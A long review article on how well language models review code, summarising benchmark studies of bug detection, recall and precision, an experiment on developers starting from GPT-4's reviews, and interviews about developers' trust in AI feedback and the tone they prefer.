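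Part of this drop probably comes from how the researchers identified the real bugs. They chose pull requests that fixed bugs and expected a reviewer to flag the lines that each fix removed or changed. If the models reviewed the merged fixes, they had to report bugs that were already gone. On a separate set of 50 real pull requests with human-selected comments, the same model had 41% recall and 33% precision, for an F1 of 0.36.

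Haiku 4.5 also appeared to do worse in Python than in other languages, though the difference may have little to do with the language. Across planted and real bugs together, it found 12.5% of the Python issues and 33% of the Go issues, but about half of the Python samples were real pull requests, compared with fewer than a fifth of the Go samples.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started from real Python bugs that developers had fixed and used the version history to find the pull request that had last changed the faulty lines. They kept only bugs that traced to a single pull request and that Claude Opus 4.5 classified as possibly preventable by a more careful review. This left 174 pull requests from 11 open-source Python projects, including 63 from Django, a web framework.

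One of the bugs was in the part of Django that turns web addresses in text into links. In web pages, some characters have a longer, escaped form, such as `&lt;` for `<`. A function that removed punctuation from the end of an address measured the unescaped text but cut the escaped version, so it cut in the wrong place and could leave the letters "lt" outside the link.

The models received each pull request's title, description and diff. They couldn't run code or open other files. They reviewed each change once, and in one of the two conditions they then reread it with instructions to look for bugs they had missed. Three other models judged whether any comment identified the known bug. The table gives the average of their verdicts.

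| Model | Bugs found in one pass | Bugs found after rereading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7% | 13% |

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial code review agent, found 8% of the bugs. Rereading helped every model, even though it added no new information about the code. After rereading, the two strongest models found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs, but only 27% and 26% of the medium-severity ones.

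Pereira and colleagues don't report precision, because a pull request may contain bugs other than the known one. Instead, they had the judges decide whether each comment was useful. For GPT-5-mini's comments after rereading, the judges' estimates of the useful share ranged from 42% to 98%. They agreed more closely on whether the model had found the known bug, with estimates from 28% to 37%.

The detection rates could be too high, because the bugs and their fixes are public and the models may have seen them in training. They could also be too low, because the last pull request to touch a faulty line may only have reformatted it. In that case the bug was older than the change under review, and a reviewer had less reason to notice it.

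### Wrong patches that pass their tests

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested newer models and gave them much more to work with. In November 2026, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches (proposed fixes) for real issues in Django. The models could open any file in the repository, run the code and write their own tests. They also received the text of the issue each patch was meant to resolve.

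AI coding agents wrote the 90 patches, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. After applying stronger tests and rechecking every label, the researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model judged every patch correct or wrong at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts.

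| Model | Effort | Wrong patches caught (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 18 | 2 | 33% | 90% |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 29 | 2 | 53% | 94% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 30 | 2 | 55% | 94% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 19 | 2 | 35% | 90% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 22 | 3 | 40% | 88% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 28 | 3 | 51% | 90% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 12 | 2 | 22% | 86% |
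| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 20 | 7 | 36% | 74% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 27 | 4 | 49% | 87% |

The precision is high partly because most of the patches were wrong. The stronger tests reject about 17% of all the Django patches that pass the benchmark's ordinary tests. With that share of wrong patches, Opus 5.5's precision at medium effort would be about 65%.

The measured recall may be too low, because the stronger tests sometimes check behaviour that the issue doesn't require. A Claude model judged that this was true for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. It found that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six, and Opus 5.5 at medium effort caught five of those. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and no person confirmed the model's judgments.

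Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews the feedback named the defect, so a developer who read only the verdict would have missed the warning.

The models rejected correct patches 27 times. Only one of those rejections described a defect that doesn't occur, and 18 described a real problem that Django's official fix also had.

Opus 5.5 could also recall many of the official fixes from its training, but this didn't seem to help. At medium effort it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it could recall completely, compared with 27% where it could recall only part. It may have compared patches with the recalled fix instead of checking whether they worked, or the patches for the fully recalled issues may have been harder to judge.

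### The trade between recall and precision

In OpenAI's study, reviews that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. Current tools still handle this trade-off differently. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), a paper about a review tool of the same name, compares several tools on the issues in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code found 13% of the issues (its recall), and 16% of its comments matched one (its precision). With Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Max, its recall rose to between 23% and 29%, but its precision was only 7% to 8%. OpenAI's Codex made fewer comments, with a recall of 5% and a precision of 28%. OpenCodeReview had a recall of 12% to 20% and a precision of 25% to 38%.

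Low precision on a list like this doesn't necessarily mean that the comments are false. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search whole repositories for bugs, a broader task than reviewing a change. They compared the agents' findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects, half of them in Python, had fixed over 18 months. The highest recall was 20.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and no model's precision exceeded 8.1%.

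However, a panel of other models examined a sample of the findings, tried to reproduce the bugs, and judged about 85% of the findings valid. Human grading of 180 findings mostly matched the panel's judgments. The agents had largely found real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed. Some may not have been worth fixing, since Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs would remain for at least ten years at the maintainers' current pace.

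More effort can now raise recall without lowering precision. In *PROBE*, GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from 5% at the lowest effort setting to 17% at the highest, while its precision stayed at about 7%. Opus 5.5 caught 12 more wrong Django patches at high effort than at low, with no more false alarms. But developers may have more to read, since Luna reported about 2,000 bugs at the lowest setting and 6,600 at the highest.

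### Defects that models still miss

In *PROBE*, failures to handle an input the code was supposed to support made up 18% of the bugs that maintainers fixed but only 8% of the agents' findings. The agents more often reported local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, which made up 19% of their findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. A reviewer can see a local mistake in the line itself, but has to know which inputs the program should accept to notice a missing case.

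Performance problems can be hard to see for a similar reason. Code that sends a separate database query for every item in a list, for example, may be harmless for ten items and ruinous for a million, and the diff often doesn't show how many there will be. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, four of the five models found none of the performance problems. But *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, found that models did relatively well on performance faults with visible signs, such as inefficient loops.

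Security faults vary in the same way. The models Kumar and colleagues tested found about 70% of them, but many were planted faults visible in the changed lines, such as a password written into the code. Other faults depend on code elsewhere. A diff may show a function that deletes a customer's account but not whether the calling code has checked the user's permission, or a shared variable but not that two threads can change it at once.

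*SecureReviewer* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could classify security faults from the diff alone. The test used 300 changes in several programming languages, 262 of which contained a fault that human reviewers had commented on. The models had to choose one of seven types of fault, including access control and concurrency, or report no issue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got about 54% right.

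Missing context can't explain all of their errors, because much smaller models that Liu and colleagues trained on similar examples got about 72% right from the same diffs. Some of the gain may have come from learning how the researchers assigned the types, since a model that found the fault but chose the wrong type got no credit. The remaining 28% may include faults that nobody could identify from the diff.

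Tests of added context have given mixed results. All eight models in Kumar's *SWE-PRBench* did worse when they were given more context. But in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), which covered only Go, adding neighbouring code and similar past changes raised the score by 3.8 percentage points when the model listed all the issues it saw, and by 1.2 points when it reported only the main issue.

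The choice of context may explain part of the difference. In an error analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that an automatic search often retrieved code unrelated to the problem. The model was then no better off than with the diff alone, and reliably caught only errors such as spelling and style mistakes. They see this as a reason to use agents that look up the context they need. Shen and colleagues' models could look up context, but the study never tested them with only the diff, so it doesn't show how much this helped.

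### Older findings that no longer hold

GPT-4o rejected 58% of HumanEval's correct solutions, but that figure is no longer a fair guide to how chat models treat correct code. Opus 5.5 rejected only 6% of the correct Django patches at every effort setting. The tasks differed, and Shen and colleagues told their models to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. But even Haiku 5.5 at medium effort, the worst result in that test, rejected only 20%.

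Chat models no longer generally miss faulty conditions either. GPT-4 Turbo missed every wrong "if" condition that human reviewers had pointed out, but wrong comparisons are among the bugs that *PROBE*'s agents report disproportionately often. Logic errors also made up about half of the functional defects that the Claude 5.5 models cited when rejecting patches.

Agents can now open other files and run the code, so reviews are also no longer limited to short, isolated programs, as they were in OpenAI's study. It is less clear whether a description of the task still matters as much as it did for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because Shen and colleagues supplied the issue text every time and have no results without it.

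## An experiment in which professional developers start from a model's review

Tests with known defects mostly score a model on its own, but in practice a person usually reads the model's comments and decides what to tell the author. Tufano and colleagues studied that step in an experiment published in November 2024, in which 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of small Python and Java programs, some from scratch and some starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to how much a current model would help. The experiment is still the main controlled evidence on how people review code when they start from a model's review.

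### Three ways to start

All but one of the participants were working as professional developers, and the other was a former developer who had returned to university. They had programmed for a median of ten years, and 24 of them had both reviewed other people's code and had their own code reviewed.

The researchers prepared six programs, each in a Python and a Java version, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. They planted 48 issues across the 12 versions, 25 of them in Python. The mix roughly followed Mäntylä and Lassenius's finding of 77% evolvability issues and 23% functional defects, although functional defects made up 36% of the Python issues. The researchers avoided bugs that would crash the program, since an author would normally notice those before asking for a review.

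Apart from the variable names, one of the Python programs originally contained these lines:

```python
if word and (word in separators or re.match(pattern, word)):
    pieces.append(word)
```

The researchers replaced them with:

```python
if word and word in separators:
    pieces.append(word)
elif word and re.match(pattern, word):
    pieces.append(word)
```

Both versions do the same thing, so no test would fail. But the new one repeats code, and a developer who later changes one branch could forget the other. Some of the other planted issues were more serious, such as one that made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16.

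The developers started each review in one of three ways:

- **No aid:** they received only the program.
- **ChatGPT's review:** they also received comments that GPT-4 had written in ChatGPT.
- **Complete review:** they also received comments on every planted issue. The researchers wrote these comments, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that a tool had generated them.

The complete review stood in for a future tool that would miss none of the planted issues.

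The developers worked in an ordinary code editor, where they could run the program and its tests. They could keep, edit or delete the comments they had received, and add their own. The researchers asked each developer to review three different programs, one under each condition, and 18 did all three. To make the comparison fair, the researchers analyzed 24 reviews per condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

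### More comments, but no more of the planted issues

| | No aid | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
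| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Total time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The means in the table, 7.1 out of 8.8, give 81%, but the two figures can both be right if the 89% is an average of each review's percentage. The developers' final reviews were about 28 sentences long, compared with 16 for the unaided reviews.

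The longer reviews did not contain more of the planted issues. The median review covered 50% of them whether or not the developer started from ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's own reviews had covered 42% on average, so the developers who started from them seem to have added few.

The quality of ChatGPT's reviews also varied a lot. It reported no issues in the Python stopwatch program, where the researchers had planted four, and 14 in the Java maze generator, where they had planted one.

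Developers who started from the complete review usually reported every planted issue, because they kept nearly all the comments. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews in OpenAI's study likewise did about as well as CriticGPT alone. The final review seems to depend heavily on how good the first one is. GPT-4's reviews brought no gain here partly because they missed more than half of the planted issues. A better model's reviews would probably help more.

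Keeping so many comments would be a problem if some of them were false. Tufano and colleagues didn't plant any false comments, so they could not measure how often developers catch them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in another field, in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In code review, a developer may need several minutes to find out that a comment is wrong, even though deleting it takes only a second.

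### How serious the extra comments were

To check whether ChatGPT's additional comments were as useful as the planted issues, the researchers asked two developers from outside the study to rate issues from 1 (no need to fix before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers had found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6.

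One of ChatGPT's review comments, for example, praised a method's logic and suggested that it "might benefit from comments explaining the rationale". Both raters gave the review comment a low score because the code was clear enough without explanatory comments. ChatGPT did not mention the hexadecimal bug.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's review led developers to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They use "high-severity" to mean the planted issues, which included minor faults like the repeated condition above. The ratings were also fairly subjective. The two raters' agreement was only 0.315 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although one rarely rated an issue 1 when the other rated it 3. The raters judged the planted issues from their descriptions in the complete reviews, and the comment on the hexadecimal bug began "There is a critical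 bug", which may have influenced its score.

So the ratings are good evidence that GPT-4 padded its reviews with small points, but weaker evidence about serious bugs, because the programs contained few of them.

### Where the reviewers looked

The unaided developers commented on 484 distinct lines between them, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371. The number of lines commented on in each review did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the developers with ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the same code as one another.

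In the Java number-conversion program, for example, three unaided developers raised eight issues on lines that only one of them mentioned. Three developers who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues. This matters to a team that asks two people to review a change in the hope that each will notice something different.

Tufano and colleagues infer that the supplied comments drew the developers' attention away from the rest of the program. That is plausible, but some of the overlap was inevitable, because two developers who keep the same comment both count as having commented on those lines, even if each also searched the whole program carefully.

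The planted issues provide a second reason to suspect a narrower search. If a developer finds half of them, ChatGPT finds 42%, and their findings overlap only as much as chance would predict, the developer should find half of the 58% that ChatGPT missed. That would bring the combined total to 71%, but the actual total was 50%.

However, ChatGPT and the developers may have found the same issues because those were the easiest to find. If ChatGPT reported only issues that the developers would have found anyway, the total would stay at 50% even if they searched as carefully as before. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how often aided and unaided developers found the issues that ChatGPT missed.

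An earlier experiment found no sign that seeing another reviewer's comment narrows a developer's search for bugs. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review a code change and showed some of them a comment about one bug, supposedly left by another reviewer. The change also contained a second bug of the same type and one of a different type. The researchers expected the comment to distract developers from the bug of a different type, but it didn't.

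The comment made a difference for only one of the four bugs tested, a missing check for an empty value, which reviewers don't usually look for. Developers who had seen a comment about one missing check were much more likely to find the other. Spadini and colleagues therefore describe existing comments as reminders.

The two experiments differ in how much the developers had to read. A reviewer given a single comment still has nearly all the work to do, but a list of nine issues can look like a finished review. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a review tool in industry, worried that colleagues would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

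### Time and confidence

Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments took 14 minutes longer on average than unaided reviews, and reviews that started from the complete review took 15 minutes longer. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a model's review saves time, but it doesn't establish that it makes reviewing slower.

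Even the complete review, in which every comment was correct, didn't save developers time. Those who started from it spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their reviews from scratch. Developers given the review didn't know that every comment was correct, so they had to check each one against the code.

Meta found a similar effect in randomised trials of a tool that drafts a fix for each comment a reviewer makes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers could see the drafts, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. Meta then showed the drafts to code authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared.

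A trial at TATA 1mg, an Indian healthcare company, seems to show the opposite. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's own GPT-4o-based tool reviewed a third of the pull requests in each repository for a month in 2024. The other two thirds formed two control groups. The median review time was about 25 minutes with the tool and 46 to 47 minutes without it.

The averages are less convincing, at 198 hours with the tool and 240 and 278 hours in the two control groups. The control groups differed from each other by 38 hours even though neither had the tool, which is almost as much as the 42 hours between the test group and the faster control group. For changes of 51 to 100 lines and of more than 200 lines, pull requests with the tool took longer per line than those in one control group and less time than those in the other.

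Khare and colleagues also differed from Tufano and colleagues in measuring elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody is working on the review. They attribute the gain largely to developers getting feedback on their code immediately instead of waiting for a colleague. A pull request can then close sooner even if the human reviewer works just as long. The trial did not count defects, so it can't show whether the faster reviews were as thorough. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, pull requests took longer to close with the tool.

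The model's review made no significant difference to the developers' confidence in their own reviews. Confidence was also nearly the same whether they started from ChatGPT's comments (3.7) or from the complete review (3.8), although the first group missed about half of the planted issues and the second missed almost none. A developer's confidence therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much a review has missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on understanding the program, and that a list of problems doesn't help developers understand it much better. They propose adding a summary of what the code does.

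### A small sample and unfamiliar programs

The experiment found no difference, but with only 24 reviews per condition, it could easily have missed a real one. Tufano and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's review changed the odds of a developer reporting a given planted issue by almost exactly zero, with a margin of error from about half the odds to twice the odds. If an unaided developer has a 50% chance of reporting an issue, the true figure with ChatGPT's review could be anywhere from about 33% to 66%.

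Everyone who received ChatGPT's review of a given program saw the same text, so the results depend on just 12 GPT-4 reviews. Another GPT-4 review of the Python stopwatch program might have found some of the four issues.

The programs were short and self-contained. The developers reviewed whole programs instead of diffs, with no project history to consult and no author to question. This kept the comparison simple, but the developers lacked much of what a maintainer would normally know. Somebody who has worked on a project for years might find more problems without help and reject bad comments more quickly, so the experiment may overstate how much such a person would rely on a model.

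People could also rely more on the model's review in larger projects. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a revision proposed in response to a review comment. Some of the revisions were wrong, and participants accepted more of those when the code was complex. If the same is true of review comments, an experiment using short programs that any experienced developer can follow would understate the problem.

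In that experiment, the researchers also labelled some revisions as written by AI and others as written by a person, and found no clear effect of the label. Perhaps a reviewer who is short of time or struggling with the code will accept a ready-made suggestion from anyone. Tufano and colleagues didn't test developers who believed a colleague had written the comments, so their results can't show whether the effects are specific to AI.

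Most of the participants were probably also new to working this way. Over several months, a developer might learn which of a model's comments to check carefully and which to ignore. That would affect the time results most, and Tufano and colleagues call for longer studies to test them.

### Experiments since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. In February 2026, Crupi and colleagues still left controlled experiments on how human and model reviewers can best work together for future research. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a paper on code review agents, still relied on Tufano and colleagues for its warning against trusting model reviews too much.

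The closest later experiment is by Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. In May 2025 they had 34 people judge nine real pull requests to a collection of algorithms written in Python. For each one, participants saw GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject it, then made their own decision. Some recommendations appeared alone, some with GPT-4o's review comments, and some with the comments and detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

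| What participants saw | Agreed with GPT-4o | Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | Mean time per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and comments | 89% | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and explanations | 77% | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

People agreed with GPT-4o far more often when they could read its reasons, so the comments clearly influenced their decisions. The experiment goes a step beyond Tufano and colleagues, who looked at what developers wrote but did not ask them to accept or reject the code.

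The explanations raised trust further, but agreement fell from 89% to 77%. The drop could be due to chance, although the participants' reasons suggest a possible cause. Everyone who expressed doubt about GPT-4o's reasoning had seen the explanations. One participant rejected the recommendation after noticing that the argument seemed to contradict it.

Every recommendation in this experiment matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so more agreement was a good thing. For the same reason, Gao and colleagues could not tell whether the comments helped people judge the code or merely persuaded them. They propose a follow-up with some wrong recommendations.

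Their evidence is weaker than that of Tufano and colleagues in other ways too. Only 16 of the 34 participants listed a developer job as their occupation, and a programming error made some pull requests appear more often in one condition than in another. The experiment had no group without AI help, so the times, which did not differ significantly, can't show whether GPT-4o saved any effort.

None of the 32 people in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) started from a model's review. The study tracked their eyes as they reviewed Python files with planted faults, to test whether reviewers treat code differently when a label says that AI wrote it.

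### Reading the model's review last

Tufano and colleagues advise developers to finish their own review before they look at the model's, because they suspect that the model's comments narrow the developer's search. A developer who has already looked through the whole program cannot be distracted from part of it, and can still add anything useful that the model found. They acknowledge that this approach will not save time.

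Every developer who got a model's review had it from the start, so the experiment did not test having developers review the code themselves first. If they searched as carefully as they would without a model, and then kept the model's correct comments, the combined review should contain at least as many real issues as either review alone. But developers who know that a model will check the code afterwards may search less carefully, and the experiment provides no evidence on that.

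Developers may not like the recommended order, either. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, each reviewed two of the company's pull requests with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model started one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it only answered questions. The researchers designed the question-only version partly because of the finding that a model's comments can make people miss other things.

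Most participants preferred to have the model's review first, especially for large changes or code they didn't know. Some would rather have used the model on demand for code they knew well. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues interviewed and observed the participants but did not count the defects they found, so the study does not show which order worked better.

One engineer worried about getting "a bit colored" by the model's suggestions and missing something else. As a compromise, the engineer described asking the model what the code does, looking for problems without its help, and then asking it whether there are any others. Reviewers would then get the summary that Tufano and colleagues thought might improve understanding, but wouldn't see the model's list of problems until after their own search.

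The model's review could instead go to the code's author, who can address the valid points before a colleague sees the code. A WirelessCar engineer suggested this as "a pre-review help". The human reviewer would then start without the model's comments, but might still assume that the model had caught the obvious problems. Tufano and colleagues left this arrangement for future work.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026), 46% of developers surveyed at a large software company often worried that relying too much on AI makes reviews shallower. Developers there had found strategies that helped with the other main problems AI had brought to code review, but not with this one.

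## What developers say about tone, effort and trust

The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment kept most of ChatGPT's comments, but the experiment doesn't show how they would have taken the same criticism from a coworker. To explore this difference, Adam Alami and four colleagues interviewed 20 software engineers for *Engagement in Code Review* about reviews of their own code by other engineers and by ChatGPT. The engineers found ChatGPT's reviews emotionally easier to take than those from other people, but said they took more effort to read.

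### Two rounds of interviews

The researchers found the engineers through Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies. Prolific doesn't check the skills people claim, so the researchers set applicants a programming task and asked them to describe a problem they had solved. Of the 20 engineers they chose, 12 had at least six years of experience, including five with more than ten. Eight submitted Python code, six submitted Java, and the others submitted JavaScript, TypeScript, C# or C++.

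Each engineer received code reviews from two or three of the others. The engineers were strangers and stayed anonymous to each other. GPT-4o, running in ChatGPT, reviewed the same code. The prompt described the model as an expert in the programming language and requested "a thorough review of the attached code".

In September 2024, Alami interviewed each engineer for 40 to 60 minutes. They first discussed the peers' reviews, which the engineer had already read, and then ChatGPT's, which Alami shared during the interview. Alami asked how the engineers had felt on first reading the model's review and whether they would respond to it as they would to a person. *Human and Machine* (Alami and Ernst, 2025) reports the first results from these interviews.

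Fifteen of the engineers returned in August 2025 for about half an hour each. Beforehand, the researchers had GPT-4o review the same code again, with a prompt adapted to each person. They told the model to act as a senior engineer and specified the review's format, tone and purpose, and how much mental effort it should take to read. One engineer might get a short list of errors in a professional tone, while another might get explanations of how to correct each error and why.

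### Harsh peers and a polite model

A finance engineer with six to ten years of experience called one peer review "brutal", and a tech lead with more than ten years called another "harsh". The same person wrote both reviews. In an interview, that reviewer said they try to assume good intentions behind other people's criticism because "Otherwise I will get very hurt", so they presumably didn't mean to be harsh.

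Thirteen of the 20 engineers dealt with criticism like this by talking to the reviewer. The finance engineer would ask what the reviewer had meant before discussing what to change. Nearly as many tried to reframe the criticism by telling themselves that the reviewer wanted to help and concentrating on the faults in the code. A senior Python developer with more than ten years of experience would remind herself, "This isn't about me."

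Two engineers became defensive. One of them, who had more than ten years of experience, would argue for his own solution and admitted, "Sometimes I can take it personally". Two others avoided certain reviewers. A Python developer said his team knew which two colleagues were "extremely picky" and asked other people instead. This spares the code's author some discomfort, but the picky colleagues might have found the most faults.

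The engineers found ChatGPT's feedback much less emotionally demanding than feedback from people. The tech lead liked its organised layout and neutral tone, and said he "wouldn't worry as much about upsetting the other person" if he disagreed. In the second round, the finance engineer said that people could be "very taxing emotionally", whereas AI offered "unbiased, unfiltered criticism".

The tech lead said the neutral, professional style of his second review would help build his trust, but a calm review can still be biased, and a model can state a false comment as calmly as a true one. Heumüller and Ortmeier had the same worry about polished writing.

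The engineers disagreed about the praise in GPT-4o's first reviews, which listed good points as well as faults. Several people with five years of experience or less found it encouraging, but a senior TypeScript developer said it "doesn't give me value". The senior Python developer said there was "just too much of it" and only wanted to know whether anything needed fixing.

So few people took part that this may not reflect a real difference between junior and senior developers. The senior Python developer also didn't object to all praise. She thought a reviewer who complimented an author's short functions would encourage the author to keep writing them.

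Some of the engineers also valued human reviews because someone had spent time on them. One Python developer thought it "only fair" to respond with an open mind to people who had made that effort. A senior developer thought ChatGPT had found everything in her code, but she felt warmer towards a peer's review because the peer had spent time reading and understanding the code, while ChatGPT had probably needed a second. Developers don't owe a model an answer in the same way, so its comments may be easier both to accept and to ignore.

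### The effort of reading a long review

The engineers complained most about the length of the first reviews and their lack of context. A senior JavaScript developer said that much of the review explained what his code did, which he already knew because he had written it. "Then I need to filter this out," he said. A Python developer with three to five years of experience read about supposed faults that weren't faults in his project. Some useful feedback was "a little lost" among the rest.

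Asking for a shorter review can remove explanations the author doesn't need, but it doesn't give the model any information about the rest of the project. The Python developer thought a colleague who already knew the project would have been more practical.

Alami and colleagues conclude that reviews from a model shift a code author's work from managing emotions to managing mental load. They base this on what engineers told them and didn't measure effort. Tufano and colleagues measured time and found no evidence that starting from a model's review saved any.

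Most of the 15 engineers who returned for the second round preferred the new reviews. A senior Python developer with more than ten years of experience found his "much better, easy to process". The tech lead said, as a compliment, that he would be "pretty shocked" to get feedback like this from a co-worker.

In general, they wanted short reviews in clear sections, with a neutral tone and a specific fix for each problem. They also wanted a brief reason for each comment, so that they could judge whether it applied. But some still had complaints:

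- The senior Python developer who had found the first review too long called the second "Clean but I would have liked more details". She could ask the model for more if she needed it.
- A JavaScript developer with one to two years of experience disliked the emojis and found the section on best practices too short.
- A Python developer accepted the errors in the second review as valid, but noted that the first had contained "more things".

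Nobody counted how many correct comments the two versions contained, so the shorter reviews may have left out real problems along with the padding. One engineer praised the second review for finding "all of the critical errors", but nobody can tell what a review missed by reading it alone.

The design of the second round also favoured the new prompt. The researchers had written the prompt to fit each engineer's stated preferences, the engineers knew that the review was a new version, and one question was whether it had changed their opinion. Because the prompt changed length, format, tone and purpose at once, the results don't show which mattered most.

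A word limit alone doesn't ensure that developers will find a review useful or concise. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), developers at the telecommunications company tested a prompt that asked for a critical review of under 50 words, with no code and only things to improve. Expert developers commented on ten of the reviews. They liked some but criticised others as irrelevant, completely wrong or still too verbose.

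### Trust, accountability and learning from colleagues

Even the engineers who liked ChatGPT's reviews didn't want to rely on them alone. "I always cross verify," said a DevOps engineer with more than ten years of experience, who had submitted Python code. Another Python developer said that if he used ChatGPT for a task and something went wrong, he would have "no one to blame but myself", whereas on a team he felt that everyone was accountable.

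This affects how authors settle disagreements. An author who disputes a colleague's comment can discuss it with them, and sometimes with the whole team. A senior JavaScript developer said their team votes on unresolved questions, because everyone would have to maintain the code, and turns some of the answers into guidelines. An author who disagrees with a model usually decides alone. Alami and colleagues suggest that this is faster but could lead authors to drift from the team's standards.

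A senior Java developer gave another reason for wanting human reviewers. She said that a model can understand "super complex" code that people often can't, but "I need my co-workers to understand my code too." If a colleague gets lost in a function, the author learns that it is hard to follow, which is an evolvability issue. The author doesn't get this warning from a model that follows the function easily.

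Reviews also teach people, although the engineers differed on whether a model can teach as well as a colleague. One had learned a great deal from a mentor's reviews early on and now wanted to do the same for others. A Python developer with one to two years of experience learned from ChatGPT, which explained how a precaution he had taken would prevent an attack.

The senior TypeScript developer wanted only the faults and their fixes from a model, but said he would be "more receptive to more detailed feedback and reasoning from a human", so his objection to verbosity was partly that the explanation came from a model.

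Most of the engineers saw the model as a first step before a review by their peers, and the tech lead described it as "part of the toolbox". Alami and colleagues recommend using it this way. They also suggest that AI could rewrite peers' comments in a gentler tone, but they didn't test this. Gentler wording could spare the code author's feelings, but it might also make a serious fault sound minor.

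### What developers at one company hand over to AI

These 20 engineers discussed one model, used on code they had chosen to submit. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by Kaia Newman and three researchers at Microsoft, covers everyday work in 2026. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, choosing most of them because they reviewed unusually many pull requests. Those who reported their experience had a median of 14 years as developers. In July and August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 2,590 people at the company, who had a median of ten years' experience.

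Many of these developers used general-purpose models, often with reusable prompts that their team maintained. Others used specialised review tools. The survey doesn't separate results by type of tool or by programming language. The table shows how 996 of the developers used AI when they reviewed code.

| Use of AI | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Understanding the pull request and guiding the review | 79% |
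| Discussing comments in order to refine or understand them | 67% |
| Drafting comments, of which the developer posts a selection | 46% |
| Drafting comments that the developer edits before posting | 39% |
| Checking whether the author has dealt with earlier comments | 34% |
| Deciding which parts of a pull request to concentrate on | 25% |
| Writing comments that go out automatically, unedited | 23% |
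| Deciding which pull requests to review first | 13% |

The most common use was understanding the change rather than finding faults. Interviewees asked for summaries, line-by-line explanations and answers to specific questions, especially when a pull request was large or in a part of the code they didn't know. Tufano and colleagues proposed adding a similar summary to a model's review.

When AI comments appeared on pull requests they were reviewing, 89% of developers said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Fifty-six percent had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, 51% had endorsed or expanded on useful ones, and only 4% mostly ignored them.

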